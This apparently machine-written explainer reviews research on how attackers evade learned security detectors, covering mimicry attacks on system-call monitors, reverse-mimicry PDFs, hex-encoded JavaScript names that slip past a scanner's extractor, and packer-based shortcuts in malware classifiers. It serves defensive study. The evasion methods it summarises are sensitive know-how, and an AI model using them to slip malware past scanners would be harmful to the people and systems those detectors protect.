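# Why security classifiers built on correlated features fail against attackers who keep the cue and change the meaning

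## What a learned detector reads, and how its cue can part from the label

A learned detector is a classifier trained on labelled examples to separate harmful inputs from harmless ones. Many spam filters, malware scanners and network intrusion monitors work this way. Developers label past messages, files or traffic, and a training algorithm finds whatever distinguishes the two groups in that collection. The feature or features the detector relies on are its cue. Training doesn't guarantee that the cue has anything to do with the harm. For example, certain words appear far more often in spam than in ordinary mail, but a message is spam because its recipient didn't ask for it, whatever words it contains. An attacker who learns the cue can keep it and change what the input does.

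### Features and true labels

A detector seldom works on the raw input x. It computes a list of numbers called features, φ(x), and applies a decision rule g to them, so its answer is g(φ(x)). In a spam filter, φ might record which of 10,000 words occur in a message. The true label o(x) is what the input really is or does. The o stands for "oracle", which *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Gao and Qi, 2016) defines as any process that generates the correct answers for a task. The oracle for a photograph is a human judge, and for a PDF file it can be a virtual machine, a simulated computer that opens the file and shows whether doing so triggers an attack. Wang and colleagues note that developers who have such an oracle still use classifiers because classifiers are faster.

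*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) points out that φ is usually not injective, so two different objects can have the same features. Suppose x is harmless, x' is harmful, and φ(x) = φ(x'). Then g(φ(x)) = g(φ(x')) for every g, because g receives the same numbers both times. Since o(x) ≠ o(x'), the answer is wrong for one of the two. More training data or a larger model on the same features will not help, because both change only g. Randomising the answer will not help either. If the rule flags this feature vector with probability q, it errs on the harmless input with probability q and on the harmful one with probability 1 − q, so the two error probabilities always add up to one.

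Network monitoring supplies a clean case. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, an article that first appeared in a journal in 2014, consider a detector that represents each packet of traffic by 256 numbers, the frequencies of the possible byte values in its contents. Take a packet that carries out an intrusion and shuffle its bytes. All 256 numbers stay the same, and the intrusion no longer works. An attacker can profit from this while the detector is still collecting examples of normal traffic. The shuffled packets do no damage, so they stay in the training data, and the detector learns to treat the byte frequencies of a real intrusion as normal. In a simulation that began with 20,000 legitimate packets, one setting of the detector looked slightly better than another when nobody attacked, and fell behind it once about 1% of the training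 data came from the attacker. (Biggio and colleagues copied the feature values directly and did not build the packets.)

Harmful and benign inputs that share a feature vector may cause few errors in ordinary use. If a share p of the inputs with that vector is harmful, the best rule misclassifies the smaller of p and 1 − p, which may be close to zero in data that no attacker has touched. An attacker who can add inputs to the smaller group at will can raise the error rate.

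### Two kinds of edit

A spammer who misspells a word typical of spam makes a label-preserving edit, because the message is still spam even though the filter's output may change. An attacker makes a label-changing edit by taking a file that a scanner accepts, keeping every feature that led the scanner to accept it, and inserting a harmful payload. The true label changes, but the features and the scanner's output stay about the same.

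Much of the research on adversarial examples (inputs that an attacker designs to make a classifier err) has dealt with edits that preserve the true label. Image researchers later formally defined examples whose edits change the true label, and called them invariance-based adversarial examples. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defined them without limiting the size of the edit, and *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) added a limit.

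The two edits exploit different faults in φ. If φ contains a feature that the oracle does not need, an attacker can change that feature to flip the detector's answer without changing the label. Wang and colleagues prove that one such feature is enough, however accurate the classifier is, provided the classifier is continuous and distance is measured in standard ways. If φ leaves out a feature that the oracle does need, the detector cannot be accurate on all inputs, and an attacker can change the label through that feature without changing the detector's answer. Resistance to one edit is therefore poor evidence of resistance to the other. For example, a program that labels every input "harmless" resists every label-preserving edit but detects no attacks.

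An attacker can often produce the same harmful file, one that the scanner accepts, by either of two routes. The first starts with an ordinary PDF invoice, which the scanner already accepts, and adds an exploit. The second starts with a malicious PDF and adds the objects and structure of an invoice until the scanner accepts it. Jacobsen and colleagues write the two routes as a pair of equations with the same end point x*. Adding the exploit changes only the oracle's answer, which is the true label, while adding the invoice structure changes only the classifier's.

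That equivalence holds only if edits can be of any size. A tester who tries only small changes to known malware may never reach a harmful file that most closely resembles a harmless invoice. It is also unclear what counts as a small change. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) observe in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* that an attacker can insert many instructions that do nothing, which changes the features greatly without changing what the file does. They add that removing a single JavaScript tag barely changes the features but may break the attack.

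Whether an attacker can use both routes depends on what the attack has to contain. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match. The stream has to show that match, so the pirate starts from the forbidden content and crops or re-films it until the matching software fails to detect it. A malware author has more freedom, because any host file will do as long as the payload still runs. The malware author can therefore search through accepted files and pick whichever one is easiest to add the payload to.

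### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful files. A cue, such as a familiar publisher's name in the file's metadata, appears in 970 of the harmless files and 50 of the harmful ones. The rule "pass files with the cue, flag the rest" correctly classifies 970 harmless and 950 harmful files, or 96% of the total. A training algorithm that maximises accuracy will learn this rule unless some other feature does better.

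The publisher's name is a correlational feature. It predicts the label in these data, but anyone can type it into a file without changing what the file does. A model takes a shortcut when it uses such a feature instead of the property it was meant to learn.

On a test set of 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful files that all have the cue, the same rule lets every file through. Its accuracy is 50%, and it catches none of the harmful ones. The opposite rule, which flags every file with the cue, also scores 50%, because it catches every harmful file but blocks every harmless one too. Because φ has the same value for all 2,000 files, the impossibility result applies to the whole set.

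| Test set | Harmless files passed | Harmful files caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the training data | 970 of 1,000 | 950 of 1,000 | 96% |
| Attacker adds the cue to every harmful file | 970 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 | 48.5% |
| Every file has the cue | 1,000 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 | 50% |

The last row is a simple distribution-matched test, in which harmful and harmless examples share source, format and vocabulary and differ only in the property of interest. It is a cleaner test than the row above because matching prevents the cue's absence from revealing the label. When only the harmful files receive the cue, the 30 files without it are all harmless. A detector retrained on that mixture could gain a little accuracy from this pattern without learning to detect harm.

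Real detectors have hundreds or thousands of features rather than the one in the example. More features make exact collisions rarer, but the argument still holds for any group of features that an attacker can set together. If most of the features are correlational, having more of them also gives the attacker more to manipulate.

### Why a random split cannot show the failure

Developers usually estimate accuracy by shuffling their labelled data, training on one part and testing on the other. Cross-validation repeats this with different parts. In the example, every split puts the cue in about 97% of the harmless test files and 5% of the harmful ones, so the measured accuracy is always near 96%. Repetition makes the estimate more precise, but the estimate still applies only to files that arrive in the same proportions as in the labelled data.

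Biggio and colleagues use the term "stationarity assumption" for the assumption that the data a detector processes in operation follow the same distribution as the data its developer collected. They argue that this assumption fails wherever an adversary is at work, and they replace it with an explicit model of the attack. The evaluator first specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge of the detector, and capability, including which features the attacker can manipulate and how far. The evaluator then uses this model to define a distribution for each class that mixes original data with data from a simulated attack.

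In the worked example, let a be the share of harmful files to which the attacker adds the cue. The rule misses those files and catches 95% of the rest, so its accuracy on equal numbers of harmless and harmful files is 0.96 − 0.475a. Testing on a random split measures accuracy at a = 0 and gives no information about a, which the attacker chooses.

The spam experiment in the same article shows that filters with similar test results can differ widely under attack. Biggio and colleagues trained eight filters, combining two learning methods with four vocabulary sizes, on 10,000 emails and tested them on the next 10,000. Without an attack, the eight did about equally well. The researchers then simulated a spammer who knew every filter's weights. Each filter adds up one weight for each word present, so the best attack is easy to compute. The spammer inserts the words that count most strongly as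 legitimate and obfuscates the words that count most strongly as spam. After 30 to 50 such changes, depending on the filter, every spam message in the test got through. The filters failed at very different rates, and a logistic regression over 20,000 words clearly lasted longest. Because the spammer knew all the weights, the result is closer to a worst case than to a forecast, but it is still useful for comparing filters that performed about equally in the ordinary test.

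A second experiment tested a system that combines a face score and a fingerprint score. When set to admit 90% of genuine users, the system wrongly admitted 0.1% of impostors in ordinary testing. That rate rose to 10% when impostors had a perfect copy of a user's face, and to about 70% when they had a perfect copy of a fingerprint. Biggio and colleagues concede that assuming perfect copies may be too pessimistic, but the result undercuts the common belief that an impostor has to fake both traits.

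An attacker may not need to discover the cue. *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019) describes an attacker who submits ordinary examples until the classifier makes a mistake, then repeats that example indefinitely. Against an image classifier with a 2% error rate, finding a mistake takes 50 tries on average, after which nearly all of 10,000 submissions are errors. In the worked example, 5% of harmful files already have the cue, so an attacker who picks harmful files at random needs about 20 before one passes, and can then distribute copies of it. This works only where failed attempts do the attacker little harm. Goodfellow also applies the argument to a fake-image detector with 99% accuracy. Someone who wants to damage a politician needs only one fake that passes and can try different fakes from anonymous accounts. The successful image may then seem more credible because it passed.

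### When a feature might stay reliable

No feature is reliable against every conceivable manipulation, so we can only judge a feature's robustness against a specified set of manipulations. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) defines a useful feature as one that predicts the label in the data, and a robustly useful feature as one that still predicts it when an attacker may apply any change from a specified set. The publisher's name, for example, is useful but not robust if the attacker can edit metadata. Three conditions might keep a feature robust in practice, though each needs to be tested against particular attacks.

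**The attack depends on the feature.** Tong and colleagues call a feature conserved if an attacker cannot change it unilaterally without compromising the malicious function. Because this definition covers only unilateral changes, an attacker might still remove the feature and preserve the function by changing several parts of the file at once. A conserved feature also may not be enough to separate malicious files from harmless ones. If every attack of some type needs a script, flagging all files with scripts catches every such attack, but it also flags every harmless file that has a script. The detector needs other features to tell them apart, and the attacker can try to manipulate those.

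**Faking the feature takes more effort or risk than the attack is worth.** Researchers have often measured an attacker's effort by the number of features that must change. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) reviews one such measure, weight evenness, which assumes that a linear classifier with evenly spread weights should force an attacker to change more features. But a spammer can alter 40 words with almost no effort, so the number of changes matters less than the difficulty of each one and the consequences of being caught. Goodfellow imagines someone who tries to get past face recognition at a guarded door by wearing glasses with a deceptive pattern. Each failed attempt risks arrest, which discourages probing. This protection mostly disappears if the same recognition system is on sale, because the attacker can buy a copy and experiment at home.

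**The attacker does not control what the detector measures.** A detector might rely on a record that somebody else keeps, or on a signature that the attacker cannot forge. For faked media, Goodfellow suggests that cryptographically signing genuine recordings may prove more useful than inspecting content, all of which the faker supplies. Whether the attacker has control needs checking at the sensor as well as in the software. A fingerprint reader belongs to the defender, but an impostor with a good enough replica determines what it reads, so some biometric systems add measurements meant to detect whether the trait comes from a living person.

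A causal feature is tied to the label by the mechanism that produces the harm, which gives us more reason to expect that link to survive manipulation. Later work on causality makes this precise by distinguishing gaming, which changes only the measurement, from improvement, which changes the outcome itself. An execution-based check adds direct evidence about o(x) because it runs the program and evaluates what happens, but it takes time and covers only the behaviour that the run triggers.

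## 2002 onward: attacks that imitate normal system calls

A program must ask the operating system to open a file, send data over a network or start another program, and each such request is a system call. Unix calls have names like open, read and write, and most take arguments, such as which file to open and whether to allow writing. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, proposed using these calls to detect intrusions. They reasoned that a running program damages a system by making system calls, so a program that an attacker has taken over should make an unusual series of them. The premise is close to a causal claim, because an attacker can do little to the rest of the machine without system calls. But attacks are only correlated with unusual series of calls, since stealing a password file doesn't require calls in an unusual order.

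### How stide works

The best-known monitor of this kind is stide, short for sequence time-delay embedding. Unlike a spam filter, it learns only from normal runs. During training, it slides a fixed-length window along the list of calls and stores every distinct sequence. After training, any window not in the store counts as a mismatch, and enough mismatches raise an alarm.

Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, illustrate the method with a normal run of seven calls: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, read, mmap. (The mmap call makes a file's contents available in memory.) A window of three fits in five positions, and the last position repeats the first, so the monitor stores four sequences:

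- open, read, mmap
- read, mmap, mmap
- mmap, mmap, open
- mmap, open, read

Now suppose an attacker takes over the program just after its first open and needs to make a read followed by another open.

| Calls the monitor records | Windows not in the store |
|---|---|
| open, read, open | open, read, open |
| open, read, mmap, open | read, mmap, open |
| open, read, mmap, mmap, open | none |

The attacker can avoid a mismatch by inserting two otherwise useless mmap calls between the read and the open. If the attack needed a write, no padding would help, because write appears in none of the stored sequences.

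Real databases are larger, but they still cover very few of the possible patterns of calls. Hofmeyr and colleagues stored 1,318 sequences of ten calls for the mail server sendmail. For an earlier version of the method, which recorded pairs of calls within a window, Forrest and colleagues estimated that the sendmail database covered about 0.00005% of all possible patterns. An attacker who chose calls at random would have almost no chance of staying within the database, but one who knows its contents can look for an attack that uses only the patterns in it.

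### The mimicry attack

*Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) turned that idea into a systematic search. Wagner and Soto assume the attacker knows how the monitor works and can approximate its database by studying similar machines. They also assume the break-in itself makes no system calls, which is true of many buffer overflows, so the monitor's first chance to detect the attack comes when the attacker starts to use the program.

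Let A be the set of call sequences that raise no alarm, and M the set of sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. An attack can go undetected exactly when A and M share at least one sequence. For a monitor like stide with a window of six, whether the next call is acceptable depends only on the previous five, so a finite-state machine can represent A. Wagner and Soto build M from one working attack and its variants, which may insert calls that have no effect or replace some calls with equivalent ones, such as one change of directory instead of nine. Standard algorithms then either find a sequence in both sets or show that there is none, which took less than a second in the experiments.

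Calls with no effect are easy to find. A call with an invalid argument fails and changes nothing, but the monitor records the same name as if it had succeeded. Wagner and Soto concluded that an attacker can neutralise nearly every call this way. The clearest exception is exit, which ends the process whatever its argument.

They tested the method on pH, a relative of stide that also slows a program down as mismatches accumulate. It was the only monitor of this type whose source code they could obtain. They trained pH to monitor wuftpd, a file-transfer server, using hundreds of large downloads over two days. They then took an existing exploit that pH detected. The exploit makes 15 system calls to gain administrator rights, break out of a restricted directory and start a command shell.

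The first search found no undetectable version, however much padding it allowed, because no path through the normal sequences led to three of the exploit's calls. The attacker did not need those calls, so Wagner and Soto reused an existing directory instead of creating one and replaced the shell with a change to the password file that adds an administrator account. The search then found an undetectable sequence of about 135 calls, eight of which carry out the attack. They also ran the sequence through stide, which reported no mismatches, so a stricter alarm threshold would not have caught it.

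So the monitor could stop the original exploit, but not a modified version that did the same harm. The three unreachable calls were not conserved features, since the attack could drop them and still compromise the machine. Wagner and Soto acknowledge that they never built the disguised exploit or ran it against pH, and that they studied only one exploit, one server and one configuration of Linux. They claim to have established that the risk exists, but not how large it is.

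### When the recorded sequence is identical

Padding replaces a suspicious record with one that the monitor accepts. An attacker can also keep a normal record and change the call's arguments, which the monitor does not record. Wagner and Soto give the example of a program that opens a shared library for reading. An attacker who controls the program can wait for that call and open the file of encrypted passwords for writing instead, and the monitor still records "open".

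Swapping the argument is the purest form of the failure because it changes the label, which padding does not, and leaves every recorded feature the same. The impossibility result for inputs with identical features therefore applies. A longer window may well block some padded attacks, because it allows fewer continuations after each call, but it can't distinguish two identical lists of names. Wagner and Soto also imagine a compromised mail program that inserts a "not" into some of the chief executive's emails, which need not change the order of calls.

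Forrest and colleagues had deliberately left out system call arguments to see how well the simplest assumption would work. They noted that some intrusions might show up only in other aspects of a program's behaviour.

### Monitors that record more

One way to counter these attacks is to record the arguments of each call. *Anomalous System Call Detection*, by Mutz, Valeur and colleagues, describes a detector that builds a profile of normal argument values for each call a program makes and ignores the order of the calls. One of its models scores the length of text arguments such as file names. If normal lengths have mean μ and variance σ², a longer string of length l scores σ²/(l − μ)², which is an upper bound on the probability of a deviation that large. With a mean of 20 characters and a variance of 25, a 30-character name scores 0.25 and a 220-character name scores about 0.0006, so padding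 a malicious string makes it look more anomalous.

The model works well against attacks that hide code in a file name, which can make the name hundreds of characters long. It doesn't detect the swapped file, because /etc/shadow, the usual path of the encrypted password file on Linux, has only 11 characters. That is shorter than the mean in this example, so the model treats it as normal. Mutz and colleagues combine several models for this reason, including one for the distribution of characters, but they state that their system will still miss an attack whose arguments are indistinguishable from normal ones. They chose their features by studying how known attacks appeared in arguments, and they accept that future attacks may look normal on all of these features.

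Wagner and Soto had suggested recording which calls fail, since so many of the padding calls do. Yi, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Mimicry Resilient Program Behavior Modeling with LSTM based Branch Models*, get similar information from the processor's record of branches. A branch is an instruction that can send the processor to another part of the code, and recent processors can log branches with little overhead. Yi and colleagues compared an open call that works with one that has an invalid pointer in place of a file name. The two logs are the same for 22 branches and differ at the 23rd, where the invalid pointer causes an error. After the first 27 branches, the working call takes 364 more to open the file, while the imitation takes 159 more to handle the error.

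That large difference should expose most of the padding in the 2002 attack. But it identifies only calls that fail, and an attacker can also pad with calls that succeed. Wagner and Soto's list includes opening a file and immediately closing it. Successfully opening the wrong file would not produce the error code either.

Yi and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict the next branch in three server programs. It assigned low probability to nearly all the recorded attack sequences, but they left tests on working mimicry malware for future work. They admit that imitation remains possible in theory against any model of program behaviour, including theirs. They argue that an attacker would struggle to find branches with no effect, which is plausible but untested.

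*Unsupervised Anomaly-based Malware Detection using Hardware Features* (Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo, 2014) did test padding, though on a coarser record. Its detector uses hardware counters, which count processor events such as memory loads and mispredicted branches. It reads four of these counts every 512,000 instructions and compares them with counts from normal runs of Internet Explorer or Adobe Reader. The rationale is that an attacker can choose system calls directly but influences these counts only as a side effect of the code.

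The researchers gave themselves full knowledge of the four events and padded the first stage of an exploit with instructions that did not affect its result. The attack code had stood out because its counts were unusually low, so padding made it look more normal up to a point, then less normal again. Detection performance fell by at most 6.5%. Against stide, by contrast, the attacker could add more than a hundred calls without one mismatch. With counters, the attacker has to keep the counts within a range, and an instruction that corrects one count often disturbs another.

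The damage could exceed 6.5%, however, because Tang and colleagues padded for only one event at a time and expected combinations to do more damage. They also described, but did not build, an attack that runs pieces of the target program's own code alongside the exploit. They called it the most powerful option against their detector, but thought it would be very hard to fit into the small space an exploit usually has. Even so, they concluded that anomaly detectors cannot be the only defence.

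### Does a conspicuous attack stay conspicuous?

Li and Das (2018) defend stide on different grounds in *Analyzing and Improving Performance of a Class of Anomaly-based Intrusion Detectors*, which reports work from 2004. They count the minimum foreign sequences in recorded intrusions. A minimum foreign sequence never occurs in the training data, although all of its shorter parts do. In the toy example, "read, mmap, open" is one, because the normal run contains both "read, mmap" and "mmap, open" but never the three together. Stide needs a window of at least three calls to catch it. In general, stide can detect an intrusion only if its window is at least as long as the shortest foreign sequence in that intrusion.

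The number of foreign sequences varies widely. Two runs of an attack on the screen-locking program xlock had 68 each, two runs of a remote attack through the system log had 78 and 42, and two runs of another attack had only 2 and 5. Li and Das argue that the large numbers will discourage imitation, because an attacker has to hide every foreign sequence to avoid detection.

The argument is weak. The counts come from recorded intrusions that Li and Das did not try to disguise, so they do not show how conspicuous the attacks had to be. An attacker also does not have to remove foreign sequences one by one, because dropping an unfamiliar call removes every foreign sequence that contains it. Wagner and Soto's program dealt with all of them at once by searching for a sequence with no mismatches anywhere, and finding the final version took a few hours of interactive work. Li and Das note that a list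 of an intrusion's foreign sequences could help someone design a stealthier intrusion.

Limited memory is a better reason to think these attacks are difficult. An exploit often has to fit into a small area of memory, and every added call takes up some of it. *On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection* (Gao, Reiter and Song, 2004) studies monitors that also record the call site, which is the place in the program that made the call, and the return addresses of the functions then in progress. The paper shows how an attacker can forge these addresses, a possibility that earlier work had largely disregarded, but the attack code then has to carry them and becomes substantially larger. Some vulnerabilities leave too little room for that, so the monitor makes them impossible to exploit in this way, but an attacker with more room can still get through.

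Gao and colleagues also observe that recording more about each call, or remembering more calls, can only shrink the set of sequences that a monitor accepts. In Wagner and Soto's terms, a finer record makes A smaller and leaves M unchanged. The attacker has to search harder but still needs only one sequence that is in both sets. A finer record also makes a normal run that training missed more likely to raise an alarm. Glass-Vanderlan, Iannacone and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Intrusion Detection Systems Leveraging Host Data*, call false alarms the most notable weakness of anomaly detection in general. Gao and colleagues set the problem aside by assuming adequate training data. In the branch experiments, a few normal runs did look anomalous, probably because they contained rare events such as a monitored computer crashing.

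More detail does not make these features causal. A branch log can show that a call failed, and a call site can show that a call came from an unusual place, but neither causes the harm. Arguments come closest, because adding an unauthorised account to the password file is itself the harm. The models of Mutz and colleagues can still miss it when they measure a file name's length and characters. A rule that named the file would do better, but it would also have to check who requested the change, since an administrator adding a user edits the same file.

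## 2017 onward: malware scanners and the features an attack cannot drop

A system-call monitor watches a program that is already running, but a malware scanner usually has to classify a file before anyone opens it. Most scanners therefore rely on static analysis, which means reading the file without executing it. The attacker writes everything such a scanner reads, but the file still has to work as an attack once someone opens it, which limits what the attacker can leave out. Researchers working on PDF scanners based a method for choosing features on that limit.

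### Harmful content in a harmless document

A PDF file is a collection of objects, such as pages, fonts and scripts, that refer to one another. Each object's path is the chain of references that leads to it from the document's root. The path /OpenAction/JS, for example, leads to JavaScript code that runs when someone opens the document. A scanner called SL2013 classifies a file by which of 6,087 common paths it contains. Its successor, Hidost, merges paths with similar meanings, which leaves 961.

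In 2013 Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto attacked structural scanners with a method they called reverse mimicry. The attacker inserts malicious content into a harmless document, rather than disguising a malicious one, and disturbs the structure as little as possible. One version, as Tong and colleagues describe it, inserts a script that refers to no other objects, so the document gains few new paths. This label-changing edit requires no knowledge of the scanner.

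Tong and colleagues obtained 500 of these files and kept the 376 that behaved maliciously in a sandbox, an isolated machine that runs a file and records what it does. In some, the script was at a path too rare to be among the scanner's features. Unless the infection also changes one of those features, the scanner gets identical input for the original and infected documents, so retraining cannot help. The researchers concluded that structural scanners may be inherently difficult to harden.

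### Finding the paths an attack needs

Conserved features are meant to stop the attacker from simply deleting whatever the scanner looks for. Tong and colleagues find them by experiment, starting with malicious PDFs whose behaviour the sandbox reliably recognises:

1. Delete one object and run the remaining file in the sandbox. If the sandbox still detects the attack, the object's path is not conserved.
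2. If the attack disappears, put the object back, then replace it with an object from a harmless PDF and run the file again. If the attack now works, drop the path from the list of candidates.
3. Repeat this for every object in every file, then combine the lists.

Combining the lists requires a judgement, because a path that one attack needs may be dispensable in another. The researchers remove a path, along with any paths that depend on it, when the files that work without it outnumber the files that need it by at least three to one. A path can therefore stay on the final list even if most of the attacks containing it would work without it. "Conserved" describes a tendency across the malware they tested, and a new attack may not need every conserved path.

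The procedure found eight conserved features for SL2013, seven for Hidost and four for a version of PDFRate, a scanner that uses 135 features based on metadata and keywords. SL2013's eight features include the paths /OpenAction/JS, /OpenAction, /Names, /Names/JavaScript and /Pages. Some of these are common in harmless documents too, but removing them can stop the malicious script from running.

Statistics on the training data were not enough to identify the conserved features. Tong and colleagues trained a linear classifier with a penalty that favors using fewer features. When they set the penalty so that eight features remained, only three were conserved. To include all eight conserved features, the classifier had to keep 510 features.

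The mismatch arises because the training data, unlike the sandbox experiment, show only which features occur together with attacks, not what happens to an attack when a feature is removed. A path like /Pages may hardly distinguish malicious files from harmless ones, so a training algorithm is unlikely to select it, even if removing it would break the attack. Other features distinguish the files well only because attackers have not bothered to change them. Many malicious PDFs have no author, for instance, but an attacker can add one in seconds.

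Conserved features alone do not make a good scanner. A classifier that used only the eight SL2013 features withstood the researchers' main attack every time, but it performed poorly on ordinary files when held to a low false-alarm rate. A rule that flags every PDF containing JavaScript raised false alarms on 4% of harmless files and missed 14% of malicious ones. At the same false-alarm rate, the eight-feature classifier still missed 11%.

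### Retraining with and without conserved features

The researchers found a better use for conserved features in adversarial retraining, in which a developer attacks the scanner, adds the successful attacks to the training data as malicious examples, and trains again. The cheapest way to do this is to simulate the attacks by changing the feature values directly, without building any files. Let x_M be the features of a malicious file and f(x) the scanner's score, with higher scores meaning more suspicious. The simulated attacker looks for features x that minimise

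f(x) + λ‖x − x_M‖²,

where the second term penalises large changes and λ sets the size of the penalty. In the standard version every feature may change. The simulated attacker can then delete the script that the attack needs, and the scanner trains on a "malicious" example that no working attack could produce. Tong and colleagues add one constraint, which is that conserved features must keep their original values.

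They tested the retrained scanners with EvadeML, which attacks real PDF files. EvadeML repeatedly inserts, deletes and swaps objects, keeps the variants that the scanner scores as least suspicious, and uses the sandbox to check that they still work. The table gives the percentage of 100 malicious test files for which EvadeML failed to find a version that evaded the scanner.

| Scanner | Original | Retrained on EvadeML | Retrained on simulated attacks | Simulated attacks with conserved features fixed |
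|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFRate, numerical features | 2% | 96% | 100% | not defined |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no features | 100% | not needed | 100% | 100% |

Fixing the conserved features greatly helped the two structural scanners. It also reduced the accuracy loss that the unconstrained simulation had caused on ordinary files. For PDFRate, the unconstrained simulation was already enough to stop EvadeML, so the benefit depends on what the scanner reads.

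Judging by EvadeML alone, retraining on EvadeML looks about as good as anything else. The researchers then tried attacks that the scanners had not trained on. Against MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose harmless features to add, most scanners hardened with EvadeML caught nothing. Those retrained with conserved features caught every attack. (MalGAN changed only the feature values here, but adding objects to a PDF is easy enough that the researchers counted it as realistic.)

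A custom attack on PDFRate exposed a different weakness, in how the scanner extracted features. The PDF format lets an author write the letters of a name as numerical codes. A PDF reader decodes them and runs the script as usual, but the scanner's feature extractor didn't decode them, so it missed the keyword and recorded no JavaScript feature even though the script was still there. A scanner that used only conserved features caught none of these files. The retrained scanner with yes-or-no features still caught 98%, apparently because it had also learned to use other evidence.

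The choice of conserved features also matters, and its effect is hard to predict. When Tong and colleagues fixed only the features that involve JavaScript, SL2013's score against EvadeML rose from 87% to 100%, while Hidost's fell from 100% to 53%. They say they do not know how sensitive the method is to small changes in the list of conserved features.

ERDALT, a method from 2025, learns features that are hard to manipulate, so developers do not have to identify such features object by object. The reliability of a learned feature still depends on which manipulations its designers considered. The extractor missed the numerical codes in the custom attack even though they were a legitimate part of the PDF format.

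### When packing becomes the cue

Packed Windows programs raise the same problem. A packer compresses or encrypts a program's code and adds a routine that restores it in memory when the program starts. Malware authors use packers to hide their programs from scanners, but ordinary software companies also use them to protect their code from copying or to make downloads smaller.

Packing is more common in malicious programs than in harmless ones, but it does not make a program malicious. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 75% of malicious programs and up to 50% of harmless ones were packed in files that a security company collected from its customers. Many training sets have an even larger imbalance, or contain no packed harmless programs at all. A classifier can then score well by treating packing as the sign of malware.

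Packing both classes tests for this shortcut. In *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018), Fleshman, Raff and colleagues did this with UPX, a popular packer, on a test set of about 80,000 files. They had trained two classifiers on about two million programs. One used n-grams, short sequences of consecutive bytes, and the other, MalConv, was a neural network that reads the whole file.

| Files tested | Error | n-gram model | MalConv |
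|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, unpacked | wrongly flagged | 7.9% | 9.3% |
| Harmless, packed | wrongly flagged | 25.2% | 31.9% |
| Malicious, unpacked | missed | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| Malicious, packed | missed | 5.0% | 7.8% |

Packing the harmless files more than tripled the false-alarm rate, which Fleshman and colleagues attribute to training data in which most packed files were malicious. Packing the malware lowered detection by four or five percentage points, so a tester who packed nothing else might have called the classifiers robust.

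By contrast, four commercial antivirus products passed about as many harmless files as before, or more, but three of them caught much less of the packed malware. One product's detection rate fell from 99.5% to 60.8%. The researchers suggest that packing had hidden the byte patterns these products search for. The fourth product caught slightly more packed malware than unpacked, probably because it can reverse UPX.

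Aghakhani and colleagues deliberately created the shortcut to see how strong it could become. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on unpacked harmless programs and packed malicious ones. It wrongly flagged 2.64% of new unpacked harmless programs and 23.40% of new packed ones. In another experiment, they packed the harmless training files with four packers and the malicious ones with five others, then swapped the two groups of packers for the test. Accuracy fell to between 0.01% and 12.57%, depending on how they divided the packers, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The classifier had learned which packer went with which label and almost nothing else it could use.

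Commercial scanners seem to rely on the same correlation. The researchers packed 613 programs from a fresh copy of Windows 10 with Themida, a packer that legitimate companies use, and submitted the packed files to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. Six of those products advertised machine learning based on static features, and at least five of the six flagged 553 of the 613 programs.

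These mistakes can also enter later training data. Researchers often label a file as malicious when enough products on VirusTotal flag it, so a harmless packed program can become a "malicious" training example. A classifier that repeats the mistake will then look more accurate when researchers test it against the same labels.

### What a packed file still reveals

One remedy is to balance the training data so that packing no longer predicts the label. Aghakhani and colleagues packed more than 50,000 programs with nine packers, although no packer worked on every program. They drew harmless and malicious examples evenly from each packer. When no harmless training example was packed, the classifier flagged 99.76% of packed harmless programs as malicious. When every harmless training example was packed, that figure fell to 16.03%, and the classifier missed about 11% of the malware.

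That result was possible because most packers leave parts of a file unchanged. It surprised the researchers, since many experts had assumed that packing hides everything useful. One of the most useful parts left unchanged was the header of a CAB file, a type of compressed archive that a Windows program can carry among its resources. These headers appeared in about 39% of the harmless programs (6,717) and about 4% of the malicious ones (1,269). They helped the classifier even though carrying an archive doesn't make a program harmless.

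Another useful feature, the size of the program's initialised data, also had little to do with behaviour. Malicious programs had larger values than harmless ones after packing with Themida and four other packers. The same malicious programs had smaller values than harmless ones after packing with MPRESS, PELock or Petite, although they still did the same things.

Balancing the packers removes one shortcut from the training data, but the classifier then relies on whatever correlations remain, and those may not hold for a new packer. The researchers withheld one packer at a time from training and tested the classifier on it. For five of the nine packers, the false-alarm rate stayed below 12%. It exceeded 40% for PECompact and tElock and reached 83.06% for kkrunchy, partly because kkrunchy removes version information that the other packers usually keep. A classifier trained on all nine packers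 also missed about 42% of packed malware collected in the wild, where attackers often use custom packers.

The researchers then wrote a packer that encrypts the entire original program. A classifier trained and tested on its output still reached 72.67% accuracy, mainly because the harmless programs in the collection were larger. When the researchers removed file size and a related measure of randomness, and chose the remaining features from a balanced set of these encrypted files, accuracy fell to exactly 50%. Harmless and malicious programs now had nearly identical features, so the classifier could do no better than guess.

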